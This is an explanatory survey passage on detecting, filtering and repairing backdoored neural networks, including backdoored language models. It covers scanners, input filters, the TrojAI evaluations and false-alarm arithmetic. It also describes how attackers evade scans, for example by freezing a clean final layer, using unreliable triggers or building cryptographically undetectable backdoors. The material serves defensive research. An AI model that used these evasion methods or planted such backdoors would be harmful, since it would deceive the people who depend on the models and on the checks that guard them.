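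If a direction reveals when the backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might switch it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor in a whole family of models without damaging them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but this requires knowing the trigger, and finding it is the harder problem. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

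Probes may still detect backdoors despite these results, because detecting a state and controlling it are different tasks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same difference in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, where a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them did not always affect the output. Changing other features, further along the path from trigger to response, could prevent the language switch or cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, whereas someone scanning an unfamiliar model would not.

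### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger may be a situation instead of a phrase, such as any prompt that implies the year is 2028. No fixed sequence of tokens represents this trigger, so a search over the vocabulary can at best find one of the many sentences that express it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers under the favourable assumption that the user already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the known behaviour, then compared that change with interpretable features inside the model. The method identified the trigger in models with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

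*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. The rewards are based on trigger inversion, but the model proposes candidate triggers in words, so they don't have to come from a search over single tokens. Unlike a scan, the training changes the model being examined.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on the same set of attacks, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

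## Checking in real time

A BAIT scan of a language model takes between 5 and 75 minutes. This is fast enough for a check before deployment, but researchers also describe "real time" checks, using the phrase for three different tasks. The time limits below are examples, since they depend on the system.

| Task | Deadline | Example of a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each input | Before the system acts on the answer | 33 milliseconds for a camera that takes 30 pictures per second |
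| Screen an uploaded model | Before anyone downloads it | 86 seconds per model for a platform with one processor and 1,000 uploads a day |
| Recheck a running model | Before an attacker can use a change in its memory | 10 milliseconds, once a second, to take up 1% of a processor's time |

A one-minute scan is fast enough to check an uploaded model but too slow to check a road sign that a car is about to pass.

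### Filtering inputs with a reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues' input filter does all the slow work in advance:

1. Reconstruct the trigger with Neural Cleanse.
2. Run clean images through the model with and without this trigger, and pick the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activations change most.
3. Measure the average activation of these neurons on clean images, and choose a threshold that few clean images exceed.
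4. When the system is in use, stop every input whose average is above the threshold.

The last step needs no extra forward pass because the model already computes these activations. In the YouTube Face model, it involves only one or two of the layer's 160 neurons. The first step took 5.2 hours for that model, or 1.3 hours with pre-selection.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. With a threshold that stopped 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models. Thresholds that stopped fewer clean images made the Trojan Attack miss rates much higher. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the reconstructed and original triggers produce different activations in these models. The filter missed less than 0.01% of triggered images when the trigger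 was a square of random colours planted with the BadNets method.

A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a camera taking 30 pictures per second, because it means three false alarms every two seconds. Wang and colleagues intended the filter to protect a system while someone repairs the model, and suggested that it could give suspicious inputs a "safe" label instead of rejecting them. The filter also covers only backdoors that the earlier scan has found.

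### STRIP: blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filter that needs no reconstructed trigger. It blends each incoming image separately with *N* random clean images and classifies the blends. If an image of a 7 is blended with a 3, then a 5, then a 0, the blends should get several different labels. If the 7 carries a universal trigger, most blends still contain the trigger and get the same label.

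STRIP measures this with the average entropy,

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ,

where *y*ₙᵢ is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*. A blend that the model classifies with certainty adds 0, and one split evenly between two classes adds 1. The user measures *H* on clean images, fits a normal distribution, and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of clean images fall below it.

With 100 blends per image, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or road signs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It missed 1.85% on digits with a square trigger. It also separated clean from triggered images perfectly when the trigger was a faint cartoon over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse can miss backdoors with large triggers like this one.

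On road signs, ten extra forward passes per image were enough, rather than a hundred. Making and classifying ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds on a Tesla K80, compared with 4.6 for classifying the original image. The extra passes were this fast because the model had only 277,000 weights and the processor could run the blends together. If a model were large enough to fully occupy the processor with one image, ten blends would take nearly ten times as long as classifying the image itself.

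STRIP uses only output probabilities, so it also works on a model behind a web service, but it needs ten extra queries. Its main weakness is label-specific backdoors. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose trigger worked on seven of ten classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but someone without triggered images could not tell where to set the threshold.

### Following an input through the layers

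Later filters use the model's internals. *IBD-PSC* (2024) multiplies the parameters of some batch-normalisation layers by a constant and checks whether the model stays as confident in its answer, as it should if the image contains the trigger. With a factor of 1.5 or more, the ROC-AUC was close to 1 for three attacks on CIFAR-10, including one that uses a warp as its trigger. The filter needs another forward pass for every rescaled copy of the model.

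Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *TED++* that IBD-PSC struggles with label-specific backdoors. They build on an earlier filter, TED, which compares an input with stored clean images at every layer. Suppose a model labels an image of a dog containing the trigger as a truck. In the early layers, the image's activations may be closest to those of other dogs, with the nearest truck ranked twelfth. Near the output, the nearest truck ranks first. An ordinary truck image should stay close to other trucks in every layer.

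TED fails when a triggered image's activations lie far from all the clean ones, because a clean image from the predicted class can still be the nearest. With fewer than 100 clean images on CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC was below 0.7. TED++ therefore uses the spacing of the clean images' activations at each layer to estimate how far from them an ordinary image should lie. Any input beyond this distance gets the worst possible rank at that layer. The method then flags the input if its ranks across the layers don't follow the same patterns as those of clean images.

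With five clean images per class, Le and colleagues report nearly perfect detection and an ROC-AUC up to 14% higher than the next best method's. TED++ needs only the ordinary forward pass, plus comparisons with the stored activations. These comparisons become more expensive with more classes. Five images per class make 50 comparisons per layer on CIFAR-10, but 5,000 on ImageNet-1k. (Anyone who implements the published pseudocode should rank the nearest truck among all stored images. The pseudocode ranks it only among trucks, where it would always come first.)

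### FIRE: correcting the answer

A self-driving car must still respond to a road sign that a filter has flagged, so Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) try to recover the right answer in *Kill it with FIRE*. They assume that a trigger shifts the activations at some layer in roughly the same direction for every image, and their method, FIRE, subtracts that shift.

FIRE needs a separate filter to flag suspicious inputs and, by default, 100 clean images. It first records the average activations of the clean images at five layers, which takes 200–250 milliseconds. For each flagged input, it then estimates the direction of the shift at a layer as

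*b* = ½ (*p* − *c*) + ½ (*p* − *p*′).

Here *c* is the average for clean images, *p* the average for all flagged inputs so far, and *p*′ the average for blurred and recoloured copies of those inputs. The copies help because blurring tends to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture. FIRE subtracts *b* from the input's activations and runs the rest of the network. If the new answer differs from the old one, FIRE returns it; otherwise it tries the next layer. Each flagged input therefore needs one extra forward pass for the copy and up to five partial ones.

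The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that received their correct label. ZIP cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. ShrinkPad only shrinks the image and fills in the border.

| Attack | Clean images, no defence | ZIP | ShrinkPad | FIRE, first flagged image | FIRE, tenth flagged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 92% | 27% | 67% | 23% | 86% |
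| Blended, a faint image | 94% | 45% | 34% | 25% | 64% |
| WaNet, a warp | 91% | 34% | 66% | 18% | 71% |
| New pattern for each image | 91% | 40% | 62% | 25% | 72% |

FIRE took 11–27 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, ShrinkPad took 3–5 milliseconds, and ZIP took about 1.4 seconds. FIRE meets the camera's limit of 33 milliseconds, but it needs several triggered images before it works well. It beat ShrinkPad in 19 of the 21 combinations of model, task and attack on the tenth image, but in only 4 on the first. A camera may photograph the same sign ten times in a third of a second, but ten nearly identical pictures probably help FIRE less than the ten different images used in the test.

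FIRE also depends on the filter that selects its inputs. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, the average accuracy on the tenth image fell from 73% to 69%. In practice, the share of clean images could be much higher. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger and the filter wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, about 98% of the flagged images are clean. FIRE would then learn mostly from clean images and also cause errors on them, because it looks for a correction that changes the model's answer, even when that answer is already right.

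| Method | Preparation | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse's filter | Trigger inversion, minutes to days | An average over a few neurons |
| STRIP | Entropy of clean images | 10 to 100 forward passes; 6.1 ms for 10 on a small model |
| IBD-PSC | Rescaled copies of the model | One forward pass per copy |
| TED++ | Activations of a few clean images per class | Comparisons at every layer |
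| FIRE | Average activations of about 100 clean images, and a filter | One full and up to five partial passes; 11–27 ms in total |

The two times come from different processors and models, so they do not show which method is faster.

### Universal Litmus Patterns: ten test images per model

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) replaced the trigger search for uploaded models with a test that takes at most ten forward passes. They trained many clean and backdoored models, then optimised up to ten artificial images together with a small classifier. The classifier uses a model's logits for these images to predict whether the model has a backdoor. They suggest that each image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, to which a backdoored model is likely to respond.

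Checking a road-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a variant of Neural Cleanse that tried every pair of classes. The patterns reached an ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.96 on road signs, depending on the architecture, and about 1 on digits and CIFAR-10. The test models had different triggers from the training models, so the classifier had not simply memorised the training triggers.

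However, the preparation takes a lot of computation. For road signs, Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 models per architecture to optimise the patterns and another 1,000 to test them. If training one model takes ten minutes, the first 1,000 take about a week. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.83 when the trigger size changed from 7 × 7 pixels in training to 5 × 5 in testing, and to 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. An attacker with access to the patterns and the classifier could also train a model to pass the test.

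The patterns performed poorly in the TrojAI programme. After Shen and colleagues trained them on 500 first-round models, the patterns reached an ROC-AUC of 0.59 on the hidden test models, against 0.91 for K-Arm. They were much faster, however, taking 0.1 seconds per model against K-Arm's 290 seconds. Shen and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted because the classes differed from one TrojAI model to the next and the triggers had little in common. The team could not use the method in later rounds because the models' structures varied too much.

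### DFBScanner: reading the final layer

DFBScanner, the weight scanner from Yu and colleagues, runs no images through the model at all. It reads only the final layer, which turns the activations *f*(*x*) of the layer before it into a logit for each class:

*z*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ᵢ.

Suppose a trigger shifts these activations by δ. For the target class *t* to beat the correct class *j*, the sum

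(**w**ₜ − **w**ⱼ) · *f*(*x*) + (**w**ₜ − **w**ⱼ) · δ + *b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ

must be positive. The first term is negative, because the picture itself favours class *j*. Training must therefore make up the difference, either by aligning **w**ₜ with δ and increasing it, or by raising the constant *b*ₜ. Yu and colleagues found that models do this in different ways. In some, the target class had unusually large average weights. In one ResNet-18 with a faint trigger, the weights looked ordinary but the constant was the largest of all classes.

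DFBScanner therefore starts from 62 indicators, such as the mean, spread and length of each class's weight vector, its constant, and how much it differs from the other vectors. A scan has four steps:

1. Calculate a selected set of indicators for every class.
2. Average them into one score per class.
3. Compare the list of scores with the average list from clean reference models, using cosine similarity. A low similarity means a backdoor.
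4. If there is a backdoor, report the class with the highest score as the target.

For example, suppose the clean reference scores for four classes are all 0.3. A model with scores of 0.3, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25 has a similarity of 0.99, while one with 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 has 0.87. A threshold of 0.95 would flag only the second model. (The formula in the paper leaves out the square roots in the denominator of the cosine.)

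The main comparison used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models for digits, CIFAR-10, road signs and TinyImageNet. DQ is an earlier scanner that uses only the average weight of each class. DF-TND is the noise-based detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and BARBIE is a 2025 method that optimises internal features.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time, 43 classes | Time, 200 classes |
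|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 14% | 73 minutes | over 24 hours |
| FeatureRE | 44% | 13% | 48 minutes | 14 hours |
| DF-TND | 22% | 10% | 18 minutes | 11 hours |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 60 minutes | 5 hours |
| DQ | 64% | 11% | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms |
| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.0 ms | 1.1 ms |

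Yu and colleagues give Neural Cleanse's overall detection rate as 45%, but their results for the four tasks work out to 58%. For the two larger tasks, they saved time by running Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND only on the presumed target class, but the times in the table are for all classes.

DFBScanner's false-positive rate of 0.95% means it flagged two of 210 clean models. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoored models but flagged 4.19% of the clean ones. At that rate, a platform receiving 1,000 clean uploads a day would get about 42 false alarms a day instead of about 10.

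**Reference models.** To choose the indicators and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, with the same tasks, architectures and attacks as in the test. When they left out half of the attacks at this stage, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points, so DFBScanner does not need examples of every attack. It still requires reference models with the same architecture and classes as the model being checked.

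DFBScanner can also run without reference models, by comparing the models in a batch with one another. With one to three backdoored models per architecture and task among the clean ones, it found 104 of the 108 across the three tests and raised two false alarms. A platform could do this for popular combinations of architecture and task, but not for a model whose list of classes no other model shares.

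*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar dependence for language models. Its scan looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights after fine-tuning, and takes its threshold from the highest-scoring clean model. The scan detected every backdoor in the tests, but two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate also scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The paper therefore recommends a normalised score. The threshold for the Qwen model family comes from a single clean model.

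**Architectures.** On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected 80% of backdoored VGG16 models and 66% of backdoored six-layer convolutional networks, compared with at least 96% for the other four architectures. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the several fully connected layers at the end of these two networks, which spread out the traces of the backdoor. On road signs, with 43 classes, DFBScanner detected at least 96% of backdoored models for every architecture.

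**Number of classes.** The largest models in the test had 200 classes, so its accuracy on ImageNet-1k is unknown. With all 62 indicators, scan time grew roughly with the square of the number of classes, from 130 milliseconds for 43 classes to 2.8 seconds for 200, probably because one indicator compares every pair of classes. At that rate, scanning a model with 1,000 classes would take about 70 seconds. The one-millisecond version avoids this by using only a few indicators, chosen separately for each architecture and task.

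An attacker who knows the method can add a penalty during training that keeps the final layer's weights and biases similar across classes. More simply, the attacker can freeze a final layer taken from a clean model and train the backdoor into the earlier layers.

| | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: loss of accuracy | Road signs: detected | Road signs: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the final layer | 65% | 1.4 points | 57% | 1.2 points |
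| Frozen final layer | 12% | 2.7 points | 2.5% | 2.3 points |

Freezing the layer also lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, a small loss for the attacker. Evading K-Arm's pre-screening reduces accuracy much more.

Freezing the final layers should also defeat HTell, Yu and colleagues' detector, which feeds random noise into those layers and takes 12.69 milliseconds per model. If the layers come from a clean model, their response to the noise is unchanged. A scan this fast can therefore find careless attackers' backdoored models among thousands of uploads, but a negative result means little if the attacker knows that the platform uses it.

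### Rechecking a model in memory

An attacker who can run programs on the same machine may be able to flip bits in the model's memory, for instance by accessing neighbouring memory cells very often. Changing the last few layers usually takes the fewest flips, which suits DFBScanner. It detected all 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 models from two such attacks, flagged none of 20 clean ones, and took 0.22 milliseconds per check. In a separate test on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, it averaged 4.84 milliseconds over models from the main comparison.

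Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that writes a backdoor into a model's weights in about 11 milliseconds. DFBScanner detected all 64 models altered this way, taking about 0.23 milliseconds for each. Yu and colleagues conclude that it can prevent such an attack on a running system, but this depends on how often the check runs. With one check per second, an attacker could use the altered model for up to a second. Checking every 10 milliseconds would shorten this to about 10 milliseconds and use roughly 2% of a processor's time.

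Anyone with a trusted copy of the weights can more simply compare its checksum with that of the model in use. A checksum is a short number computed from all the weights, so the comparison would reveal almost any change in any layer, without reference models or a threshold. A checksum takes longer to compute for a large model, because every weight must be read, and the comparison cannot show whether the trusted copy already had a backdoor. DFBScanner is more useful when no trusted copy exists.

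### Trigger inversion within these limits

Trigger inversion can be fast enough to screen uploads. DECREE scans a small image encoder in 15 to 20 seconds, well within the example's limit of 86 seconds per model. K-Arm exceeds this limit, taking 224 seconds to scan an ImageNet model, but three processors could scan 1,000 such models a day. If a platform ran K-Arm only on the models that DFBScanner flagged, about 42 clean ones plus any backdoored ones, one processor would need less than three hours. Label-specific scans take longer, about 4,000 seconds per ImageNet model.

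None of these methods can reconstruct a trigger in the time available to classify a camera image. More processors can search several classes at once, but they cannot run the steps of one search at the same time, because each step starts from the result of the last. In Gao and colleagues' test, a forward pass took 4.6 milliseconds, so a step with a backward pass would take about 9. A search of 1,000 steps would then take 9 seconds, and only three steps would fit in 33 milliseconds. Wang's code starts to shrink the mask only after ten successful steps in a row. Rechecking a running model this way would keep a graphics processor busy all the time and still leave an altered model in use for minutes.

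A trigger reconstructed in advance can still improve a fast check. Neural Cleanse's filter uses it to choose which neurons to watch, and Ahlers and colleagues point out that FIRE could use it too. Stamping the trigger on clean images would give the direction of the shift in activations before the first attack, so FIRE would not need flagged inputs to learn it. They tested this with 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. At the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of the model's clean accuracy in 10 of 21 cases, and the largest gap was 13 points. However, they used the attackers' real triggers and picked the best layer afterwards. A reconstructed trigger that produces different activations from the attacker's, as in the Trojan Attack models, would probably give a less accurate direction.

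## How far to trust a result

Developers usually test a detector on models they have trained themselves, and several detection rates fell when other researchers repeated the tests. The TrojAI programme provides a more independent check. From 2020, competing teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluators, mainly at NIST, ran them on models the teams had never seen.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

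The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kinds of model and trigger. It began with image classifiers and later covered models for language tasks, object detectors, agents that learn by trial and error, security software such as malware detectors, and large language models. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The largest had 9 billion weights.

In most rounds, the evaluators published a training set of models and kept the test and holdout sets on NIST's machines. A team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the test models without a network connection. Since a team could submit about twice a day, it could in principle adjust its detector to the test set by trial and error. The evaluators used the holdout set to check for this.

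Detectors also had a time limit, which was 10 minutes per model in the first object-detection round. Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours, or 300 times as long, so the scores in that round come from methods that take shortcuts.

The evaluators made later rounds harder by publishing fewer training models. The first round had 1,000, while some late rounds had only one clean and one backdoored model. Most users have even less, since someone who downloads a single unfamiliar model has no labelled models of the same kind on which to set a threshold.

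### What trigger inversion achieved

The table shows the ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list in their chapter on trigger inversion for three teams, led by Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington. A dash means the chapter lists no result.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
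| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Positive or negative reviews, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Positive or negative reviews, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Summarising text, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
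| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The best entries scored close to 0.9 for almost three years while the tasks changed, which is good evidence that the approach works on more than one kind of model. But results depended heavily on the team. In February 2021, scores on the same image classifiers ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, so a user cannot expect 0.9 from a scanner just because it uses trigger inversion.

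The list also favours the approach because it covers only the 17 of about two dozen detection rounds in which these methods reached acceptable results. It includes SRI's entries for reinforcement learning, which also scored 1.00, although the method described for those rounds does not reconstruct a trigger. That method measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its observations.

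### Overfitting and weak transfer

To find out how specialised the detectors were, NIST ran submissions from the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on the models from all three. The Purdue team's second-round detectors did well on that round's models, somewhat less well on the third's and poorly on the fourth's. Some of the team's fourth-round detectors also worked well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well on their own round but not on the two earlier ones. All three rounds used image classifiers with planted triggers, so even a modest change in the models could make a good detector perform poorly.

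Overfitting also occurred within a round. In the fourth round, three early submissions by the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests the team had made it less specialised. In the cases examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test models.

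Moving to another kind of data was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain.

The evaluators also looked for properties of a model that make detection harder. Well-known architectures and datasets often made little difference, but the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training passes did. A customer who downloads a finished model may not know any of these settings. Models with few classes were also harder to judge. These patterns are tentative because the tests covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. In one image round, the evaluators analysed around 300 models out of roughly 900 million combinations.

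### Success, cost and language models

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. They also say it is less feasible for large-scale or real-time use, because it often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. They call large language models an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

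These judgements are compatible because the praise for trigger inversion is relative to the programme's other main approach, weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models with a set of reference models, but on large architectures the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion could do better on the larger models and still be slow.

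The verdict on language models is harder to reconcile with two scores of 1.00. However, the test set for that round contained only 12 models. If six were backdoored, and the scores for clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with a long-run ROC-AUC of 0.9 would have about a one-in-five chance of ranking all 12 perfectly. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Purdue team's entry, BAIT, which scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round without any tuning. But BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and SRI's entry looked for text the model had memorised, so neither score shows that a detector can reconstruct triggers in language models.

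The next language-model round, in October 2024, had 136 test models. The submitted detectors had an ROC-AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing. This larger test is much stronger evidence for the pessimistic verdict than the perfect scores are against it.

### What a flag is worth

Public models are a useful test of false alarms because nobody trained them to evaluate a detector. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers covering 42 datasets and ran Neural Cleanse on some of them. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the models for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

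Zhang and colleagues assumed that all these models were clean. They inspected the reconstructed triggers by hand and concluded that the alarms were false. Inspection is weak evidence because a reconstructed trigger may look nothing like the attacker's, but it seems very unlikely that a fifth of the public models for a standard task have backdoors. If trigger sizes are normally distributed, a threshold of 2 should flag about 21% of clean ten-class models, so chance alone could explain the result. The lower rate for SVHN, which also has ten classes, suggests that the close match for CIFAR-10 is partly coincidence.

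Zhang and colleagues also argue that models trained for security research differ from those people use. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in well-known papers on other attacks averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public ones.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored, using a detector with a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 10 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is correct. In a TrojAI round, where half of the models have backdoors, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

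The calculation is easier with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × true-positive rate / false-positive rate.

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 97. On the platform, that raises them from 1:999 to about 1:10. If a user already suspects a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a flag raises it to 92%. For Neural Cleanse on the public CIFAR-10 models, a flag multiplies the odds by at most 4.8, even if the scan catches every backdoor. On the platform, Neural Cleanse would produce about 2,100 false alarms.

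The rates in the example are also far better than those of a typical TrojAI winner. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.91 finds only about a third of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 1%. The platform would then get three genuine alarms and 100 false ones. To find 97% of backdoored models at that false-positive rate, a detector would need an ROC-AUC of about 0.9985.

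For half of the platform's alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, about half of them clean.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors with the rates in the example would both flag about nine backdoored models and one clean model. But if half of the 100 false alarms come from natural triggers that set off both detectors, about 50 false alarms remain.

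There is some evidence that combining methods helps in practice. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University combined the best detectors from different TrojAI teams, and the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. However, they used labelled models from the same round to weight the detectors.

### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the detector catches the type of backdoor in question, and most tests use backdoors that work nearly every time. TrojAI's evaluators, for example, normally left out models with unreliable triggers. But an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

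The evaluators later tested the detectors on some of the models they had left out. In a question-answering round, the weaker backdoors reduced ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05. For language models, the evaluators ran the best detectors from four teams on 12 backdoored models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. These detectors had all scored 1.00 in the official test, but their scores on the 12 models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

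Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They showed how to construct such backdoors in two situations.

In the first, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Different inputs need different signatures, so the defender has no fixed trigger to reconstruct, and finding an input that activates the backdoor would mean forging a signature. The attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, but someone with the weights may notice the part of the network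 that checks signatures.

In the second, the defender has all the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the resulting model is computationally indistinguishable from a clean one. The proof covers models much simpler than those in ordinary use, mainly ones with a fixed random first layer and a trained final layer. It does not show that the attack is possible in a standard deep image classifier or language model.

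One reply is that defenders should rely less on detection. Reese and colleagues cite the work as evidence that repair may be a practical alternative, since it might remove a backdoor that no scan can find. They also expect buyers to notice backdoors that depend on an unusual network architecture, because a buyer can compare the network with its published design.

The proof shows that no scan can guarantee a model is free of backdoors. It does not establish how common undetectable backdoors are, and scanning can still detect backdoors planted through ordinary data poisoning. But some attackers can evade gradient-based searches without cryptography, so a clean scan should not replace checks on where a model came from.

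### Confirming a flag

After a model is flagged, the first check is to stamp the reconstructed trigger on images that the search did not use, from classes other than the suspected target, and count how many the model assigns to that target. If the trigger works on nearly all the search images but only a third of the new ones, it is probably fitted to the search images, and the flag deserves little weight. Repeating the search with different images and a different starting point also helps, because a strong backdoor should usually lead to the same target again.

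A high success rate shows that the model has a weakness, but not that someone planted it, because a natural trigger can pass the same test. Comparing the trigger's features with those of the two classes, or searching for a trigger in the reverse direction, can help distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one. The user can also try the trigger on a model someone else trained for the same task on different data. A planted trigger should have little effect there, while one made of ordinary class features may still work.

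### Rejecting or repairing the model

If a trustworthy replacement is available, rejecting the model is safer than repairing it. Wang and colleagues point out that there may be no replacement, for instance because the task is unusual or because the user depends on one supplier's pretrained model. If the alarm was false, repair may reduce a clean model's accuracy for no benefit.

Wang and colleagues repaired their models by unlearning. They took 10% of the original training images (all of them for the small PubFig dataset), stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of these, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one pass over the data. This takes between a hundredth and a tenth of the computation of training from scratch. The table shows the results, with attack success always measured using the attacker's real trigger.

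| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Attack success after retraining with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| YouTube Face | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| PubFig | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trojan Square | 70.8% | 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
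| Trojan Watermark | 71.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. In the face models, most of the remaining risk came from the mismatch between the reconstructed trigger and the real one, since retraining with the real one worked better. An attack success rate of 6.7% may still be too high for a door that opens by face recognition. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would get in about 65% of the time.

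TrojAI's measure for repairs, called fidelity, combines both effects:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before).

A perfect repair scores 1. The repaired GTSRB model scores 0.96 despite losing accuracy, and the repaired YouTube Face model scores 0.93 despite keeping a weak backdoor. If a user cares more about accuracy or more about removing the backdoor, it helps to check the two parts of the score separately.

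Repair worked much less well on language models. In TrojAI's round on repairing them, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. Clean models count as fully repaired from the start. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. One team reduced the average attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four possible answers per question, no better than guessing.

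### Why removal stays uncertain

Wang and colleagues could check their repairs with the attacker's trigger. A user has only the reconstructed trigger, and a repair may disable it while the original still works, as happened when they pruned the Trojan Square model. A second trigger may also survive the first repair. The user can scan the repaired model again, but a clean result has the same limits as any other clean scan.

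Some methods avoid this dependence by not using a trigger. Selective Amnesia, from a TrojAI team, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both the normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but has no direct way to check that the backdoor is gone.

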